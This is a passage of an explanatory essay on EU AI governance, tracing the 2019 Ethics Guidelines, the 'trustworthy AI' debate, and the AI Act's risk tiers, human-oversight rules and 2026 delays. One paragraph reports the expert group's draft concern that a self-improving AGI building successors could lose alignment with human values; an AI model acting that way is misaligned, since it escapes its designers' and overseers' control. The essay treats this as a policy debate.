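Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate, and proposed spending 12.5 per cent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network for teaching and outreach across all European universities. He was right that academics would depend less on the sale of AI, but the money he proposed would go to them.

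### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also dismissed the guidelines' central term, "trustworthy AI", as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Good, robust AI, he argued, would only make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving badly. In his view, the phrase was really meant to develop markets, and the ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

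Participants in the September 2018 workshop had similarly objected that AI is only a tool, and some commenters on the draft had argued that trust is a relation between people. The experts responded with a new paragraph that defined "trustworthy AI" to include the people, organisations and technology around the software as well as the software itself, "encompassing the trustworthiness of all actors and processes". Under this definition, Metzinger's unethical company does not have trustworthy AI, even if its software runs well.

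That deals with his example, but it somewhat weakens the phrase "trustworthy AI". If trustworthiness depends on who uses a system and what for, the phrase is shorthand for something like "AI in trustworthy hands". A label on the product cannot guarantee that, because the same software could be trustworthy in one hospital and not in another.

Philosophers have since tried to give the term a firmer meaning. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) calls trustworthiness a contested notion and develops an account he gave in 2025. He starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that we trust a person when we think she has committed herself to something and we count on her to follow through. On his account, an AI system deserves trust if it meets the commitments that go with its intended use, such as a level of accuracy or safeguards against bias. These commitments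 need not be moral, but they have to be written down so that an auditor can check over time how well the system meets them.

One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month and insists that it is still the same system. Its accuracy is stable, but its explanations have become useless to the doctors, and some of them no longer trust it. On Ferrario's account, the doctors have a case they can support with documents, because the system may have stopped meeting commitments on which its approval was based.

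This gives "trustworthy" a use that has nothing to do with marketing, but it does not quite refute Metzinger. The provider of a triage program, not the program itself, made the promises and is to blame if the program does not fulfil them. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call the system trustworthy or to say that it reliably does what a trustworthy provider said it would do. The second wording makes it clearer who has to answer for a failure.

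The phrase could have served companies' interests without a company having invented it. The workshop report attributes the preference for "trustworthy" over "trusted" only to "some experts". Metzinger later saw more merit in the commercial idea. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he called the basic European approach exactly right and suggested that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against American and Chinese competitors who were ahead in most other respects.

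### The long-term risks

The possibility of much more advanced AI divided the experts more than any other subject. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had included a section on it in the December draft, with a warning that it was "highly controversial" among the members. The section mentioned three possibilities: AI that has conscious experiences, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI not limited to particular tasks, that improves itself without supervision. The draft described all three as very unlikely in the near future, but argued that a small chance of great harm justified some research. According to its footnotes, conscious machines could suffer in large numbers, and an AGI that kept building more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had taken care to put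 them in.

Metzinger was one of those who wanted to keep this. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was not a member, worked with him on some passages towards the end, without success. According to Klöver and Fanta, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. The opposition therefore did not come only from industry, and Smuha confirms that opinions on AGI often cut across interest groups. She adds that most members accepted the need to assess long-term risks in general. They disagreed about whether those risks included AGI and artificial moral agents, and were still arguing in the last hour of the last meeting. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was also a member, but the centre did not report what position he took.

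The final version of the Ethics Guidelines recommends, in a short paragraph, keeping unspecified long-term concerns under regular review. AGI, artificial consciousness and superintelligence appear only in a footnote, as examples that some people take seriously and many others consider unrealistic.

The draft guidelines could say in 2018 that all existing AI was specific to one domain, but that is no longer true. By December 2026, single general-purpose models were writing software, solving famous open problems in mathematics and doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' own AI research. The members who wanted a fuller section have turned out to be right about AGI, and the word "unrealistic" now looks mistaken. This progress is much weaker evidence about consciousness, because a system can be very capable without anyone knowing whether it feels anything.

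### The Commission's endorsement

On the day the Guidelines came out, the Commission adopted a Communication about them, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Commission had around 700 active expert groups, and Smuha notes that their reports only rarely become the subject of a Communication, which needs the agreement of every commissioner. The commissioners agreed to this one within weeks.

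The Commission welcomed the experts' work as "valuable input for its policy-making". It backed the seven requirements more firmly, saying that it supported them and encouraged others to apply them, but it did not make them binding. Its description of human oversight included the "human-in-command" approach, which the European Economic and Social Committee had called for in 2017, and it used the term in the same sense as the committee.

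The title brings together trust and "human-centric", and the text joins them more closely. The Commission wanted to establish "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI known for ethical and secure products", but it was inconsistent about which idea comes first. In one place it called trust "a prerequisite to ensure a human-centric approach to AI". A few paragraphs later, it wrote that building AI around people is what makes it "worthy of the public's trust". The experts' December draft had clearly treated human-centric design as one of the things that make AI trustworthy.

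Commenters had persuaded the experts that "made in Europe" was too narrow, yet the Commission still hoped that the brand would give European companies a competitive advantage. Metzinger did not need inside knowledge to suspect that the phrase had a commercial purpose, because the Commission stated that purpose openly, alongside the protection of rights.

The Commission said that the experts' Guidelines built on the work of the European Group on Ethics and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. It traced the growth of international discussion about AI ethics to Japan's presidency of the G7 in 2016. None of the Communication's 24 footnotes cites the EPSC.

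## From voluntary guidelines to a risk-based law, 2019 to 2026

On 16 May 2018 Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission's digital department, told members of the European Parliament that the department would not propose a law on AI before Juncker's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Petitjean in *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and much of what the Act requires came from the experts' voluntary Guidelines.

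### The decision to legislate

When the Guidelines came out in April 2019, the Commission gave itself a year to see whether companies would follow the seven requirements or whether it would have to regulate, according to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. FERMA, a federation of risk managers' associations, expected the trial of the experts' assessment list to be central to that decision, and described the Commission as cautious and inclined to regulate sector by sector.

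On 26 June 2019 the expert group published its second document, recommendations on policy and investment. Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) counted 33 recommended actions. The experts asked the EU to map and evaluate existing laws that bear on AI, and to consider a compulsory assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, which Catelijne Muller and Virginia Dignum co-founded, also lists a risk-based approach to new rules, a precautionary approach to especially risky AI, and a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The experts also called for work on defining "red lines", a term they had removed from their Guidelines a few months earlier.

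BSA (2019), a lobby group for software companies, supported the risk-based approach. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* objected that the experts' main aim was to get as much AI as possible into use quickly, but applauded the call to ban citizen scoring. Even if the two sides disagreed about how to classify particular uses, a risk-based law could appeal to both because it promised few duties for most software and strict ones for the uses that campaigners feared.

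ALLAI's summary also includes a recommendation that regulators consider data advantages when they assess market power under competition rules. This is much closer to the EPSC's 2018 paper, which asked governments to update competition policy, than anything in the April 2018 strategy or the Guidelines. In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) still criticised the experts for failing to acknowledge key issues of power and infrastructure in the information economy. The recommendation did not reach the AI Act, which has no rules on market power.

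In July 2019, as the candidate for Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days in office. She made this promise before the trial of the assessment list had finished; it ended on 1 December, the day she took office. Her instructions to Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, were weaker. In the passage given in Bruegel's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence?*, she tells Vestager to "coordinate the work on a European approach" and does not mention legislation. Industry still hoped for restraint, and in November DIGITALEUROPE (2019) urged policymakers to build on existing law and look for evidence of specific problems before proposing "new prescriptive rules".

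The Commission met the deadline by publishing a White Paper, a consultation document, on 19 February 2020. It proposed compulsory requirements for "high-risk" uses. To qualify, a use had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and also be risky in itself. A hospital's appointment-scheduling software would normally meet the first condition but not the second. Because this test would miss dangerous uses in sectors considered safe, the Commission also counted recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, as high-risk in any sector. Other uses could earn a voluntary label.

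The White Paper also gave a reason for moving beyond voluntary guidelines. According to the Commission, feedback on the Guidelines had shown that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, a gap that the law was meant to fill.

### Where the duties and the risk tiers came from

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, the two reached a deal that December, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and other non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

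The best-documented influence on the law is the expert group's. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission dated the preparatory work to the group's appointment in 2018. In the memorandum accompanying the proposal, it wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. *From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes et al., 2025) likewise traces Articles 8 to 15 of the Act to the Guidelines' seven requirements, and *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) describes the two lists as closely aligned.

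The articles match the Guidelines well but incompletely. Human oversight has its own article, and robustness shares one with accuracy and cybersecurity. Transparency became duties to document a system, keep logs and give instructions to the organisations that use it. Fairness narrowed mainly to checking data for bias, and privacy stayed largely in data protection law. Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart in these articles. Article 9, on managing risk throughout a system's life, resembles product-safety practice at least as much as it does the Guidelines.

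The Act sorts AI into levels of risk, which the Guidelines did not do. It bans a few practices and imposes heavy duties on those responsible for high-risk systems. For chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems, it requires that people be informed. Most remaining software faces almost no new obligations. Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, depend on what a model can do.

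Part of this structure comes from EU product-safety law. For decades the EU has set essential requirements for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Manufacturers show that a product meets them, often by following an agreed technical standard and sometimes with an independent assessor, before putting the CE mark on it. The AI Act uses the same procedure for high-risk systems. Product law is also the basis for one of the two ways an AI system can count as high-risk, which is to serve as a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under rules listed in the Act. The other is to have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. That list replaced the White Paper's two-part test.

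Product law does not explain why the Act's scale runs from no new duties up to a ban. The experts had recommended in June 2019 that regulation should depend on risk, with red lines for the worst uses. That October, Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed a more detailed scheme with five levels: no special measures for harmless systems, transparency duties, approval before use, continuous supervision, and a complete or partial ban. The European Commission described this scheme in its White Paper, but it is less certain that it copied it, because the White Paper only separated high-risk uses from the rest, and the EU's privacy law already demanded more of organisations whose data processing was risky. The German proposal is the closest earlier match for the Act's tiers, but the general idea had several sources.

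### Human oversight

Human oversight is the easiest of the seven requirements to trace from the Guidelines to the Act. The Guidelines described a "human-in-command" approach, under which people could decide not to use a system in a particular situation, or override its decision. One question in the assessment list was whether the developer had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it in any particular situation, override its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The two texts share so many details that coincidence is very unlikely.

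A bank might, for example, use AI to help decide on loans. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list, so the developer would have to design the system so that a loan officer can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and reject its recommendation. The developer would also have to help the officer stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The bank would have to assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. However, Article 14 does not require the officer to review every application, and the bank still decides whether to use AI for lending at all. The European Economic and Social Committee's original idea of human command had included that wider decision about whether to use AI.

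### Citizen scoring and the return of the red lines

Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann had listed citizen scoring among the uses that Europe should rule out, but the Guidelines treated it only as a "concern" and allowed it with a clear justification and proportionate measures. Less than three months later, the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Engadget's *Experts urge EU to ban AI-designed social credit ranking systems* (2019) noted that the group included people from Google and IBM. Industry members who had resisted red lines in the ethics text evidently did not, or could not, keep this one out of the group's advice to lawmakers.

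The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. It described the practice as evaluating people's "trustworthiness", the same quality the EU wanted in its AI. The final version of Article 5 drops that word and also covers companies.

Article 5 bans scoring only if the system rates people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and the score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must also be either out of proportion to the behaviour or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. A city would probably break the rule if it cut a tenant's housing support because an AI system had marked her down for unpaid library fines. A bank could probably still use an AI system to refuse her a loan because of her repayment record, though the system would be high-risk.

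The Act treats the other three items on the 2018 list differently. Article 5 prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The Act requires concealed AI to be disclosed. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Two of the four items on the list therefore became at least partial bans.

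### What stayed voluntary

One purpose of the AI Act, stated in Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". This phrase was not in Article 1 of the Commission's proposal. Parliament proposed it in June 2023, and the Council accepted it. The Act defines dozens of terms, but not "human-centric" or "trustworthy", so a company cannot break the law simply by selling AI that is not human-centric.

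Parliament had proposed an article requiring everyone who developed or used AI to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, closely based on the seven requirements. The final Act has no such article. The seven requirements appear instead in Recital 27, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. There the legislators called them "non-binding ethical principles" and named the risk-based approach as the basis for the binding rules. In Recital 165 they encouraged companies to adopt elements of the Guidelines voluntarily, along with measures on environmental sustainability and inclusive design.

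Environmental well-being therefore remains mostly optional. The main exception is that developers of general-purpose models must generally document how much energy their models use, though they do not have to reduce it.

Article 4 applies to AI at every level of risk except the banned practices. It originally required companies and public bodies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. This was the closest the Act came to a general duty to equip people to control the technology, and legislators weakened it in 2026.

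### Is acceptable risk enough for trust?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argued that the EU had conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The system can then go on the market as AI that people are supposed to trust. But people's trust in a system, particularly one used by a public authority, also depends on whether they trust the authority and feel that it treats them fairly. An expert may find a welfare-fraud detector's error rate acceptable while the people under investigation do not. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt concluded that the EU was overselling the Act's ability to create trust.

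The best reply is that "acceptable" is a stricter standard than it sounds. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the term to established principles of proportionality and precaution, and to the safety engineering rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. The Act supports this reading because providers must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and must keep monitoring a system after they sell it. People therefore have at least one good reason to trust a system that meets this standard.

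The reply is convincing about safety but does not settle who should judge which risks are acceptable. For most uses on the Annex III list, the provider assesses its own system, and the people it affects have no formal part in the decision. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, point out that the Act deals with threats to human rights, which are harder to measure than physical injuries. A manufacturer can estimate how often a lift will fail, but there is no agreed rate at which a hiring system may discriminate. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, defends regulation by risk but finds that important parts of the Act do not really follow it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt are right about the word "trustworthy", which suggests more than the Act's requirement that providers control certain risks.

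### The Digital Omnibus and the position in December 2026

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Articles 8 to 15 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

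The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards were indeed late. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

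As of early December 2026, the AI Act's bans in Article 5 apply, as do its duties for general-purpose models and most of its duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. The articles that turn the experts' requirements into duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. More than seven years after the Guidelines, the Act still does not require a bank to have human oversight of its loan-scoring system, though other laws, including data protection law, already limit what the bank may do.

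Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said that Brussels had only gained time. She is largely right about the content of the high-risk duties, which the legislators left mostly intact. But the delay will have lasting effects, because the later the duties start to apply, the more systems will escape them. For example, if a company lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it makes the tool for public authorities, in which case it has until August 2030 to comply.

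The omnibus also changes Article 4, so that employers must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. It moves AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements. It also eases the conflict between checking a system for bias and protecting personal data, which had troubled commenters on the Guidelines. More organisations may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for these checks if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards.

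The legislators also banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans have been in force since 2 December 2026. A general image generator can fall under either ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

The EU still uses both terms, but they no longer determine its priorities. In March 2025 the European Commission still described its AI strategy as an effort to make the EU a world-class centre for AI and to ensure that AI was human-centric and trustworthy. The AI Continent Action Plan, published the following month, concentrated on computing power, data, adoption by industry, skills and simpler rules. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aimed to make strategic sectors more competitive and Europe less dependent on foreign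 technology, and encouraged organisations to consider AI first when looking for solutions. The omnibus opens by repeating that the AI Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and later justifies new standards by the need "to enhance competitiveness and innovation".
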